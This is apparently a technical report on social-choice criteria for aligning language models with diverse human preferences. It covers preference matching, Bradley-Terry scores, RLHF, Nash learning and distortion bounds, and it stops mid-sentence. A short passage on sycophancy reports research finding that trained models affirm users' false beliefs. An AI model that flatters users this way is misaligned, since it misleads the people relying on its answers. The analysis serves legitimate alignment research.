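# Matching a population's preferences: distribution-level criteria for aligning language models, and which methods meet them

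## Why the target can be a distribution and not a single best response

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and samples one, so two people who type the same question can get different replies. This probability distribution is the model's *policy* for the prompt. To make a model behave as people wish, developers mostly adjust its policy with human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and training shifts probability towards the ones they prefer.

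People comparing two responses may disagree because one of them has made a mistake or because they want different things. Suppose 60% of a population prefers one answer to a political question and 40% prefers another. A model could give the majority's answer every time, or it could give the two answers in the proportion 60 to 40. Which of these counts as alignment with the population depends on the standard, and most of the available standards come from *social choice theory*, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision. Its classical results concern elections, where the ranking or the winner matters. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that for a generative model the distribution over responses matters more than either, and proposes criteria for that distribution. The most basic criterion, *preference matching*,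 requires the model's output distribution to reproduce the population's pairwise preference ratios whenever a single distribution can do so.

### Preferences, win rates and scores

A *preference profile* records how each person in a group ranks or compares the possible responses to a prompt. In the classical version, every person ranks all the responses. Xiao and colleagues also allow a looser version, in which a person can compare only some of the pairs and can have cyclic preferences, such as preferring response A to B, B to C and C to A. The looser version is probably closer to commercial annotation, where a second label on the same pair would double the cost.

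The *win rate* P(A≻B) is the share of people, or of comparisons, that prefer A to B. The two win rates of a pair sum to 1. Most alignment methods take only win rates as input, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026). This loses information, because win rates do not show which people hold which combination of views.

The *Bradley-Terry (BT) model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, compresses the win rates further, into one score per response. It gives each response a score r and assumes that

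P(A≻B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Win rates depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no win rate. A gap of zero means an even split, and a win rate of 60% corresponds to a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Scores can reproduce any win rate between two responses short of unanimity, but they often can't reproduce all the win rates among three or more, because the formula requires the odds to multiply. For example, if people prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 2 and B to C at odds of 2 to 1, the formula requires that they prefer A to C at odds of exactly 3 to 1. A profile is *BT-embeddable* if some set of scores reproduces all of its win rates exactly.

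### Two ways of training on preferences

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the standard method, has two steps. First, developers fit a *reward model*, a network that scores any response to any prompt, so that its scores make the recorded comparisons most likely under the BT formula. This means minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The comparisons often come from longer rankings. In the procedure Xiao and colleagues take as typical, labelers rank four to nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

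Second, developers train the policy π to score well, while charging it for departing from a reference model π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation is over responses y sampled from the policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and β is the weight of this penalty.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does not use scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Google DeepMind, 2023), which introduced the method, sets up a game in which two policies, π and π′, each draw a response. The payoff to π is P(π≻π′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its response, and π′ receives the remainder, so the payoffs sum to 1. The goal of training is to find the policy that does best against its worst-case opponent, max over π of min over π′ of P(π≻π′). When both players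 use such a policy, the game is at a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither can gain by switching to another policy alone. Because the payoffs are win rates, the method also applies to profiles that no set of scores fits. Practical versions also add KL penalties, though most of the theory is about the game without them.

### Voting rules and their axioms

Voting rules take in a preference profile, but they differ in what they return. Arrow and the economists after him mostly studied rules that return a full ranking, while political scientists have been more interested in rules that return a single winner. A *probabilistic aggregation rule* returns a lottery, or probability distribution over the responses. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) observe in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that a language model trained on comparisons is already such a rule.

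Two classical voting rules matter for RLHF. The *Borda rule* scores a response by the sum of its win rates against all the others, which on ranked ballots is equivalent to giving it one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. The *Copeland rule* scores a response by the number of rivals it beats by a majority, however narrow. The two rules can pick different winners, as in an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red wins under Borda with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although a majority put blue first. Blue wins under Copeland because it beats both rivals. Halpern and colleagues explain that in RLHF, fitted BT scores follow the Borda order in the idealised case and the Copeland order if developers first reduce the labels to majority votes.

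| Rule or method | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | the win rate of every pair | a score per response, hence a ranking and a winner |
| Copeland | the majority verdict on every pair | a score per response, hence a ranking and a winner, often with ties |
| RLHF | individual comparisons | a score per response, then a policy |
| Nash learning | the win rate of every pair | a policy, that is, a lottery |

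Theorists choose between voting rules by *axioms*, conditions that a good rule ought to meet, but no rule can meet all of them. Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no ranking rule can respect unanimity and also make the order of A and B depend only on how people order A and B, unless one person dictates the result. Dropping some of these conditions allows many rules, which can pick different winners. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which Borda and two other well-known rules elect three different winners. The voters' first choices split 8, 9 and 6, so each rule selects a single winner that most voters did not rank first.

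Xiao and colleagues examine RLHF against four axioms, all of them conditions on a ranking:

- *Pareto optimality*: if every comparison between A and B favours A, the output ranks A above B.
- *Majority consistency*: if more than half of the people rank A first, so does the output.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if there is a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the output is that ranking.
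- *Condorcet consistency*: if there is a *Condorcet winner*, a response that a majority prefers to each other response, taken pair by pair, the output ranks it first.

*Smith consistency* extends the Condorcet condition to populations that have no Condorcet winner. The *Smith set* is the smallest set of responses in which every member beats every response outside the set by majority. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if no pair is exactly tied, there is only one way to divide the responses into layers so that each layer is a single response or a cycle and every response in a higher layer beats every response in a lower one. The top layer is the Smith set, and it contains only the Condorcet winner when one exists.

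Work on Nash learning applies a stronger version of these conditions to the policy instead of a ranking. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a game Condorcet consistent only if, whenever a Condorcet winner exists, the game has a unique solution that gives the winning response probability 1. A game is Smith consistent only if every solution puts all of its probability on responses in the Smith set. Liu and colleagues proved that standard Nash learning meets both conditions when there are no ties.

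### Three test populations

Three small populations are enough to show differences between most of the methods and criteria. The *first-choice share* of a response is the fraction of people who rank it first. The figures below come from simple arithmetic on the profiles.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 60% A≻B, 40% B≻A | one third each: A≻B≻C, B≻C≻A, C≻A≻B | 45% A≻B≻C, 45% C≻B≻A, 10% B≻A≻C |
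| Win rates | P(A≻B) = 60% | P(A≻B) = P(B≻C) = P(C≻A) = 67% | P(B≻A) = P(B≻C) = P(A≻C) = 55% |
| First-choice shares | A 60%, B 40% | 33% each | A 45%, B 10%, C 45% |
| Borda scores | A 0.6, B 0.4 | 1 each | B 1.1, A 1.0, C 0.9 |
| Copeland scores | A 1, B 0 | 1 each | B 2, A 1, C 0 |
| Condorcet winner | A | none | B |
| Smith set | A | A, B and C | B |

Population 1 is the plainest disagreement there can be, and Xiao and colleagues use it (as three voters against two) to motivate preference matching.

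Population 2 is an example of the Condorcet paradox. Each individual ranking is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores fit these preferences, because they would need r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A. Liu and colleagues drew random mixes of the six possible rankings of three responses and found a cycle in about 6% of them. They also proved that if people draw their rankings from a standard random model with bounded weights, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. A prompt to a language model has very many possible responses, so cycles among them look hard to avoid, though random rankings are a crude picture of real opinion.

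Population 3 has two large blocs that each rank the other's favourite last, and a small group in between. Few people rank B first, but nobody ranks it last, and it beats each rival by 55 to 45. Pairwise majority votes give the ranking B≻A≻C, which is the smallest group's ranking. The majority preferences contain no cycle, but the profile is still not BT-embeddable, because 55 to 45 for both B over A and A over C would imply about 60 to 40 for B over C, not the actual 55 to 45.

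### Why the classical axioms do not suffice

In their original form, the axioms are conditions on a ranking. In Population 1, Pareto optimality imposes nothing, because neither response has unanimous support, and each of the other three axioms requires only that A rank above B. If we rank responses by their probability under the policy, a policy of 60% A and 40% B passes, and so does a policy of 99% A and 1% B. A reward model also passes if it scores A above B by any amount. Under the BT formula, a gap of 0.01 between the scores gives A a probability of 50.2%, while a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. The axioms therefore don't determine how often the model produces B, the response that 40% of people prefer.

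None of the four axioms applies to Population 2, because it has no unanimous pair, no majority favourite, no ranking consistent with the pairwise majorities and no Condorcet winner, so a model that always answers A passes all four.

This is partly because of the stage of the pipeline at which the axioms apply. People who use a model interact with its policy, not its reward model, and Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model with desirable aggregation properties does not necessarily produce a policy that has them.

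Stating the axioms for the policy directly, as Shi and colleagues do, fixes the proportions, but at the wrong values for anyone who wants proportional output. A is the Condorcet winner of Population 1, so a policy that meets the strong condition gives A 100% and B 0%. Proportional output gives them 60% and 40%, so no policy can do both. The conflict doesn't require cycles or more than two responses. With two responses, it arises at every win rate strictly between 50% and 100%. The strong condition requires the same output for a 51-49 split as for a 99-1 split, but if two people in a hundred change their minds, so that 51-49 becomes 49-51, the required output flips from always A to always B.

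The margins can be just as thin with more responses. Liu and colleagues give an example with four, in which one response beats the other three in 53, 52 and 51% of comparisons, and those three form a cycle. Under the strong condition, the narrow winner gets all of the probability.

The strong Smith condition does not help either. In Populations 1 and 3, the Smith set contains only the Condorcet winner, so the condition requires the same all-or-nothing output. In Population 2, the Smith set contains every response, so the condition again leaves the proportions open.

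A softer condition would require the Condorcet winner to get the largest probability, but not all of it. The 60-40 split in Population 1 satisfies this. Population 3 fails it if the output follows first choices, because B gets 10%, less than either of its rivals, even though a majority prefers B to each of them. A defender of the Condorcet winner could reasonably reply that first choices are the wrong thing to reproduce in such a population, since B is the compromise that both blocs can accept, and a model that follows first choices gives every person their least favorite response 45% of the time. On the other hand, nine in ten people rank something above B, and they would never see it if the model always answered B. The axioms cannot settle whether the output should be a compromise or a cross-section of opinion.

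Maura-Rivero and colleagues hold that a model should return the response a majority prefers, and they criticize RLHF for sometimes failing to do so. Xiao and colleagues object that a model that generates only the majority's response ignores the minority entirely.

### Drawing one winner and answering many people

Voting theorists have long studied rules that output probability distributions, or lotteries. Conitzer and colleagues mention a large literature on such rules and cite work by Peter Fishburn from 1973. The rule closest to Nash learning is the *maximal lottery*, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues credit to Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984). Let M be the matrix whose entry M_AB is the number of people who prefer A to B minus the number who prefer B to A. A lottery p is maximal if pᵀMq ≥ 0 for every lottery q. This means that when one response is drawn from p and another from q, on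 average at least as many people prefer the response from p as prefer the one from q. The maximal lottery puts all the probability on A in Population 1 and on B in Population 3. It randomizes only when there is no Condorcet winner, as in Population 2, where each response gets probability one third.

So a voting rule that outputs a lottery is not necessarily proportional, because voting theorists use lotteries to fill a single office. Officials draw once, and everyone lives with the result. A 40% chance for the less popular candidate is then a 40% chance that the minority's choice governs the majority, so it makes sense to use chance only when majorities contradict one another. Xiao and colleagues distinguish their criteria from this tradition because it typically studies the probability that a candidate wins.

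A deployed model samples a new response for each request. If 10,000 people put the same question to a model with a 60-40 policy between A and B, about 6,000 receive A and 4,000 receive B. If the policy puts probability 1 on A, all 10,000 receive A. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, because any single answer leaves out considerations that matter to one side. Liu and colleagues apply this concern particularly to prompts that ask for opinions rather than facts. That seems right, since giving 40% of users a wrong date because 40% of annotators got it wrong helps no one. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues more generally that differences between social choice and RLHF affect how well-known voting theorems should be interpreted when applied to language models.

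The contrast with an election is weaker for a person who asks only once. They see one sampled response, and if the model samples without regard to who is asking, someone in Population 1's minority gets the response they prefer only 40% of the time.

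## What preference matching requires, and when it is a sensible goal

For Population 1, preference matching means that the policy produces A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The criterion is harder to state with more than two responses, and two papers that share three authors define it differently.

### Two published definitions

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, take a reward model as given. A policy π matches a reward model r if, for every response y to a prompt x,

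π(y|x) = exp r(x,y) / Σ exp r(x,y′),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y′. This formula is called the *softmax* of the scores. With only two responses it reduces to the BT formula, so a score gap of 0.41 gives a 60-40 policy.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues, writing in 2025, start from the preference profile instead. Their axiom says that an aggregation rule must return the distribution p with

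p_i : p_j = P(i≻j) : P(j≻i) for every pair of responses i and j,

whenever such a distribution exists. The printed axiom abbreviates the right-hand side to P(i≻j), but the paper's worked examples, which turn a 60% win rate into 60 to 40 and a two-thirds win rate into 2 to 1, only make sense with both terms.

The 2024 definition always has a target, because any set of scores has a softmax. It compares the policy with the reward model, so a policy can meet it even when the reward model misrepresents people's preferences. In Population 2, the three responses are in symmetrical positions, so a fitted reward model scores them equally and the matching policy gives each a probability of one third, although two thirds of the population prefer A to B. The 2025 definition compares the policy with people's preferences directly. It requires nothing in Population 2, because no distribution has the right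 ratios. The two definitions agree when the scores reproduce every win rate exactly.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues conclude that RLHF satisfies their axiom. Their result applies to the reward model followed by a softmax, but not to the later training step, in which the KL penalty also affects the policy.

### When a matching distribution exists

Xiao, Shi and colleagues state that a matching distribution exists exactly when the profile is BT-embeddable. The proof is short if no pair has unanimous preferences.

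Suppose first that scores r reproduce all the win rates. Let p_i = exp(r_i) / Σ exp(r_k). Dividing p_i by p_j cancels the sum and leaves exp(r_i) / exp(r_j). The BT formula gives the same value for P(i≻j) / P(j≻i), so p has the required ratios.

Now suppose that a distribution p has the required ratios. Because no pair is unanimous, every p_i is above zero, and we can set r_i = ln p_i. The two win rates of a pair sum to 1 and stand in the ratio p_i : p_j, so

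P(i≻j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)).

This is the BT formula, so the profile is BT-embeddable. The matching distribution is also unique, because the ratios determine the probabilities up to a common factor and the probabilities must sum to 1.

The proof gives a quick test of whether matching is possible. The odds around any three responses must multiply to 1, because (p_A/p_B) × (p_B/p_C) × (p_C/p_A) = 1. Population 1 passes automatically because it has only two responses. Population 2 fails because the odds are 2 to 1 at every step, so their product is 8. A would need twice the probability of B, B twice that of C, and C twice that of A, which is impossible. Population 3 also fails, with a product of 11/9, even though it has no cycle.

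With more responses, a population would pass only by coincidence. Ten responses have 45 win rates, but ten scores contain only nine independent gaps, so the other 36 win rates would have to take exactly the values that those nine imply. In a real population, they almost never will. Read strictly, then, the 2025 axiom settles the two-response case and rarely applies beyond it, which is consistent with its being proposed as a minimal requirement.

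The axiom must also refer to the population's win rates, not the recorded ones. Xiao, Shi and colleagues say that in practice at most one labeler usually judges each pair, so the recorded win rate is 0 or 1. Developers would have to estimate the population's win rate from labels on similar pairs.

### From pairwise odds to a choice among many

People compare two responses at a time, but the model samples from all possible responses. *Luce's choice axiom*, an assumption that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, links pairwise choices to choices from the full set. Under this axiom, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on which other options are available. For example, if people choose coffee over tea at odds of 3 to 2, they still choose them in that ratio when the menu also has water. If they also choose tea over water at odds of 2 to 1,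 the ratio of coffee to tea to water is 3 : 2 : 1, so people choosing from the whole menu pick coffee 50% of the time, tea 33% and water 17%.

In general, Luce's axiom makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(r), which is the softmax formula in the 2024 definition. So if people obey the axiom, the matching distribution is also the distribution of their choices from the full set of responses. This is probably what most readers understand by matching a population's preferences.

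But the axiom is an assumption about people, and ordinary populations can violate it. Suppose half of a population ranks A≻B≻C and the other half ranks C≻B≻A. Every pair splits evenly, so equal scores reproduce all the win rates, and preference matching requires giving each response a probability of one third. If people chose from all three, though, half would pick A, half would pick C, and nobody would pick B. Adding C to a choice between A and B therefore takes away all of B's support and none of A's. The axiom also tends to fail when two responses are near-duplicates with the same supporters.

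One could defend B's third as a compromise, but the usual argument for matching is that the output should reflect what people choose.

### The case for proportional output

The main argument for preference matching concerns the treatment of minorities. Xiao, Li and colleagues imagine that 51% of labelers prefer one response and 49% the other. An accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher, and a policy trained only to maximise the score then gives the first response every time. They also cite Santurkar and colleagues, who found that language models expressing opinions often put more than 99% of the probability on the dominant view.

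Their other example is a restaurant chain choosing whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The right decision may depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, so a model that exaggerates the leading preference could lead the chain to choose the wrong dish. Preference matching works best when someone samples a model many times as a stand-in for customers. A manager who asks an assistant once and hears "vegan" learns very little about the split, so an answer that states the split would be more useful.

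There is another argument from welfare economics, which neither paper makes. Suppose each person in Population 1 gets a benefit of 1 from their preferred response and 0 from the other, and the policy gives A with probability p. The average benefit is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. *Nash welfare*, which Halpern and colleagues describe as a more egalitarian objective, multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them. Applied to expected benefits, it amounts to maximising p^0.6 × (1 − p)^0.4, which is highest at p = 0.6, the matching policy. The product is zero if either group gets nothing, which rules out always answering A. So proportional output follows from a recognisable idea of fairness, at least with two responses and equal stakes.

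All of these arguments concern prompts that have no single correct answer. A typical prompt in the 2024 paper is "Please suggest a drink", for which coffee and tea are both good replies. The 2025 axiom contains no such restriction, so whoever applies it must first separate these prompts from those with a correct answer. Many prompts will be hard to sort because they mix fact and taste. A question about a diagnosis has a correct answer, but people can reasonably differ about how bluntly they want to hear it.

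### Disagreement that does not come from values

A 60-40 split between responses A and B can arise in several ways. Perhaps 60% of people firmly want A and 40% firmly want B. Perhaps everyone mildly prefers A and picks it 60% of the time. Or A may be correct, and B may contain an error that 40% of labelers missed. A's win rate is the same in all three cases, but in the second and third there is no minority to represent, and a policy that matched the split would give the worse response 40% of the time.

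Standard practice tends to treat disagreement among labelers as noise. Halpern and colleagues note that RLHF treats conflicting labels as noisy observations of a shared truth, and that many prominent deployments replace them with the majority label before fitting the reward model. Xiao, Li and colleagues interpret disagreement as a sign of diversity and cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two earlier projects with trained labelers. These rates don't show which interpretation is correct, since careless labelers disagree too.

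Asking each person to judge the same pair twice can help show whether a split reflects firm preferences or inconsistent answers, provided they answer afresh each time. If preferences are firm, everyone gives the same answer twice. If everyone picks A with probability 60%, only 52% are expected to do so (0.6² + 0.4²). Halpern and colleagues report a related theoretical result that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing preferences, but two can identify the mix of preference types under mild structural conditions. A developer with a single label per person therefore has no basis in the data for choosing between matching and a majority vote. Developers would also need to check facts, because repetition would not catch an error that the same labelers miss both times.

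### False and harmful views

People can also prefer responses that are bad by other standards. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study why language models affirm users' beliefs, even false ones, more often after training. They trace the increase to a bias in human preference data, which optimization against a learned reward amplifies.

A matching policy would reproduce labelers' bias without amplifying it. If 70% of comparisons favour a flattering falsehood, a matching policy gives that response 70% of the time, while a majority policy always gives it. If only 30% favour it, the matching policy still gives it 30% of the time, and the majority policy never does. Matching is therefore safer than following the majority only where most labelers are wrong.

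Developers can remove unacceptable responses first and apply the criterion to the rest. This works because removing a response doesn't change the ratios among the others. If A, B and C are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 and developers exclude C, the matching policy becomes 60% A and 40% B. But preference matching gives no guidance about what to exclude, and on political or moral questions, people may disagree about that more than about the remaining responses.

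### Average satisfaction

If a developer wants to maximize users' average satisfaction, proportional output is a poor way to do it. A policy's average satisfaction is a weighted average across the responses it gives, so it can never exceed that of the best single response. In Population 1 with equal stakes, always answering A satisfies 60% of people, while the 60-40 policy satisfies 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

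Comparisons may not show which response is best on average, because they record strength of preference badly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how much average utility is lost as a result. In its model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where η measures how reliably choices follow utilities (the paper writes β, which this report uses for the weight of the KL penalty). A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

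Some loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison and the number of responses is large, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η),

which is about 1.1 for η = 1, 2.5 for η = 5 and 5 for η = 10. Their proof uses a population in which a small group loves one response and everyone else slightly prefers the others. For instance, take η = 5 and ten responses. Just under 20% of people have utility 1 for A and 0 for the rest, and the others have utility 0 for A and 0.1 for each of the rest. The small group picks A over any rival 99% of the time, and the large group picks the rival 62% of the time. A tenfold difference in utility has become only a fourfold difference in how far the choices lean from 50%, and all the win rates come out at exactly 50%. Always giving A would yield an average utility of about 0.20, against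 0.08 for any other response.

The matching policy here is uniform and yields about 0.09, so matching the proportions can leave out how much people care. Any method that sees one comparison per person has the same limitation, because it cannot tell which of ten candidates is A.

Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion in this model, with or without a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference. Matching has no comparable guarantee. Suppose everyone gives A a utility of 1 and each of 999 other responses a utility of 0, again with η = 5. A beats each of the others in 99.3% of comparisons, but the softmax formula gives it a probability of only e⁵ / (e⁵ + 999), or 13%. The average utility is 0.13 when 1 was possible, a distortion of nearly 8, and the distortion grows without limit as the number of bad responses increases. A language model has an enormous number of possible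 bad responses, so this may be the most serious practical problem with the softmax definition. Xiao, Li and colleagues use a variant that considers only responses resembling natural language, which excludes gibberish but not fluent answers that nobody wants.

Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in η when there is a KL limit. Without one, the distortion is at least about η for large η and at most of order η². They construct a case with three responses, A, B and C, in which nearly all comparisons involve C. The majority likes C best, likes A a little and gets no utility from B, while a tiny minority likes only B. A and B both almost always lose to C, but the minority's votes can raise B's win rate just above A's, so the reward model scores B higher. The reference model almost never produces C, and the KL limit keeps it that way. RLHF can then only favor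 A or B, and it favors B because of the higher score. By direct calculation, a minority of 0.02% is enough at η = 10, and the average utility of A is then about 500 times that of B.

Haghtalab also co-wrote a 2026 reply with Oko, Ulichney and others, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which analyses RLHF with clipped rewards. The paper attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the reference model and the distribution that supplies the compared responses. In a representative case, ignoring smaller factors, the distortion grows as η times a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. When the distributions are the same, the distortion is of order η, which is the best possible up to a constant. The paper's lay summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

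In the textbook pipeline, people compare responses generated by the reference model, so there is no mismatch and the reply's favourable result applies. The exponential case looks more relevant to developers who reuse comparisons collected from other models. The reply's result supports using RLHF to raise average utility, which is a different goal from preserving the proportions.

### One draw per user

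Each user sees only one sampled response, so if Population 1's policy changes from always A to a 60-40 split, members of the majority are no longer certain to get a good answer, while each member of the minority gets a 40% chance of one.

A policy that depends on who is asking can avoid this trade-off. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give an example with two responses and two equally common types of user. Each type gets utility 1 from its favourite response and 0 from the other, and the two types have different favourites. Every fixed distribution over the responses, matching or not, yields an average utility of 1/2, while giving each type its favourite yields 1. Brodkey et al. point out that models with user accounts already have information about users, such as custom instructions and stored memories. They propose a method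 for learning a single policy whose output depends on which of several known, possibly overlapping groups the user belongs to.

They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per respondent and used held-out ratings to measure how satisfied people would be. The distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The experiment was small, concerned only taste, and did not compare the method with a matching policy. It does suggest that a fixed 60-40 policy wastes relevant information about the user when developers have it.

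However, groups rarely agree completely, so personalizing to a group still requires choosing between the majority's response and a proportional mix. Personalization is also much less attractive for political questions than for coffee, because it would give each person the answer they already favour, whereas a proportional policy would sometimes give them the opposing one.

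## Preference equivalence and group preference matching for populations that no single score can describe

Preference matching imposes no constraint when no distribution can reproduce a population's win rates, which is usually the case with more than a handful of responses. Preference cycles alone make this common, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes reward-based alignment as statistically fragile for this reason. The 2025 paper by Xiao and colleagues therefore proposes two further criteria. *Preference equivalence* requires equal probabilities for responses that are interchangeable in the preference profile. *Group preference matching* divides the population into subgroups whose preferences a single score can describe, then averages the subgroups' matching distributions.

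### Interchangeable responses

In Population 2, one third of people rank A≻B≻C, one third B≻C≻A and one third C≻A≻B. Each response comes first for a third of people, second for a third and last for a third. The profile doesn't favour any response, so it seems fair to give each a probability of one third.

The published wording of preference equivalence doesn't quite capture this. Xiao and colleagues call two profiles equivalent if some one-to-one relabelling of the responses turns one into the other. They call two responses equally preferred if exchanging them in every ranking produces a profile equivalent to the original. But exchanging two responses is itself a relabelling, so the new profile is always equivalent to the original. Taken literally, the axiom makes all responses equally preferred in every population and so requires a uniform policy. In Population 1 it would require a 50-50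 split, whereas preference matching requires 60-40.

Requiring instead that the exchange leave the profile unchanged would be too strict for the case that motivated the axiom. Exchanging A and B in Population 2 produces B≻A≻C, A≻C≻B and C≻B≻A, rankings that nobody in the population holds.

Under a reading that works, A and B are interchangeable if some relabelling of all the responses turns A into B and leaves the share of people holding each ranking unchanged. In Population 2, replacing A with B, B with C and C with A turns A≻B≻C into B≻C≻A, B≻C≻A into C≻A≻B, and C≻A≻B into A≻B≻C. The rankings and their shares stay the same, so all three responses must get equal probability.

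On this reading, the criterion follows from two standard conditions. *Anonymity* means that the output does not depend on who holds which ranking. *Neutrality* means that relabelling the responses relabels the output in the same way. If a relabelling turns A into B, neutrality makes B's probability after the relabelling equal to A's probability before it. If the relabelling also leaves the profile unchanged, except perhaps for who holds which ranking, anonymity makes the output the same before and after, so A and B have the same probability.

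This makes preference equivalence a weak requirement. It applies only to exact symmetries, so it does not constrain policies for Populations 1 and 3. If Population 2 has 3,000 members and one of them switches from C≻A≻B to A≻B≻C, the symmetry disappears and a policy that always answers A passes. A policy that ignores people's preferences and picks uniformly at random passes for every population. Xiao and colleagues prove that a fitted reward model followed by a softmax also passes. The criterion can detect a method that favours a response arbitrarily, but not one that neglects a minority.

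### Averaging over subgroups

Group preference matching is much more demanding. Xiao and colleagues divide the people into K subgroups, each with a BT-embeddable profile. If subgroup k contains a share w_k of the people and has the matching distribution p_k, the target is

p* = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_K p_K.

The policy must equal p*, the average of the subgroups' matching distributions weighted by subgroup size. Suppose 70% of people belong to a subgroup whose matching distribution gives A, B and C in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, and the other 30% to a subgroup with the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. The target is then 40% A, 33% B and 27% C. This target exists even though the population as a whole is not BT-embeddable. For it to be BT-embeddable, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C would have to equal the odds of A over C, but the product is 1.54 and the odds of A over C are 1.5.

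Xiao and colleagues stress that their target summarises the rankings people gave, without assumptions about how the rankings arose. That distinguishes it from a *mixture model*, which has a similar formula but requires a statistician to assume that each ranking comes from one of several hidden random sources and to estimate those sources from the data.

They prove an existence theorem and a uniqueness theorem about it. The existence theorem is that every population in which each person ranks all the responses can be divided into BT-embeddable subgroups. They prove this by putting each person in their own subgroup.

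One person's win rates are all 0 or 1, and no finite scores produce those. With three or more responses, no distribution has the required ratios either. If a person ranks A≻B≻C, the ratio of A to B must be 1 : 0, so B has probability 0, and B and C cannot then also be in the ratio 1 : 0. The appendix handles this by taking a limit, starting with a person who picks the higher of two neighbouring responses with probability 1 − ε. Each response then has ε/(1 − ε) times the probability of the one above it. With three responses and ε = 1%, the probabilities are 98.99%, 1.00% and 0.01%. As ε shrinks to zero, the probability of the person's favourite approaches 1.

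The theorem needs this limit because Population 2 has no valid division without it. In any group that contains all three rankings, the odds around the cycle multiply to at least 8, but BT scores require a product of 1. In a group with only B≻C≻A and C≻A≻B, B has the same odds against C as against A, so C and A would need equal scores, yet everyone in the group prefers C to A. The other two pairs of rankings fail in the same way. That leaves groups in which everyone holds the same ranking, which are BT-embeddable only in the limit. Once the definition admits limits, the target for Population 2 is one third each.

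Xiao and colleagues reach the same figure with a different division. They put the person who ranks A≻B≻C in one subgroup and the other two people in another. They reason that everyone in the first subgroup prefers A and nobody in the second does, so A gets 1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 0% = 1/3. But the second subgroup is the pair of rankings just considered, which is not BT-embeddable, and one of its members prefers A to B. The claim that nobody in it prefers A is true only of first choices, so they are counting first choices instead of averaging matching distributions.

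The existence theorem also assumes complete rankings. A person whose preferences form a cycle has no BT-embeddable profile, even in the limit, and a single person cannot be divided further. The criterion therefore does not cover the looser profiles that Xiao and colleagues consider realistic for commercial annotation.

### The target depends on the division

A population can often be divided in several ways, so the criterion is well defined only if all valid divisions give the same target. The uniqueness theorem states that they all do. Its proof depends on the claim that a BT-embeddable group's matching distribution is the average of its members' matching distributions. If that were true, every division would give the same average over the whole population.

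Xiao and colleagues assert this step without deriving it. It holds with two responses, because A's win rate is then simply the share of people whose favourite is A. With three responses it can fail, and plain arithmetic is enough to show it. Let A and A′ be two phrasings of the same answer, and B a different answer:

| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| A≻A′≻B | 30% |
| A′≻A≻B | 30% |
| B≻A≻A′ | 20% |
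| B≻A′≻A | 20% |

The population splits evenly between A and A′ and prefers each to B by 60 to 40. It is BT-embeddable, with A, A′ and B in the ratio 3 : 3 : 2. Treating it as one group gives a target of 37.5% A, 37.5% A′ and 25% B, while treating each person as a separate group gives 30% A, 30% A′ and 40% B. Both divisions are valid under the definition, so the theorem is false as stated. Intermediate targets are also possible. For example, keeping a representative half of the people together and separating the rest gives B 32.5%.

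An obvious repair is to use as few subgroups as possible, which would select 25% here. It doesn't work for Population 3, where 45% rank A≻B≻C, 45% rank C≻B≻A and 10% rank B≻A≻C. One group is too few, since the profile is not BT-embeddable, but there are two ways to make do with two groups:

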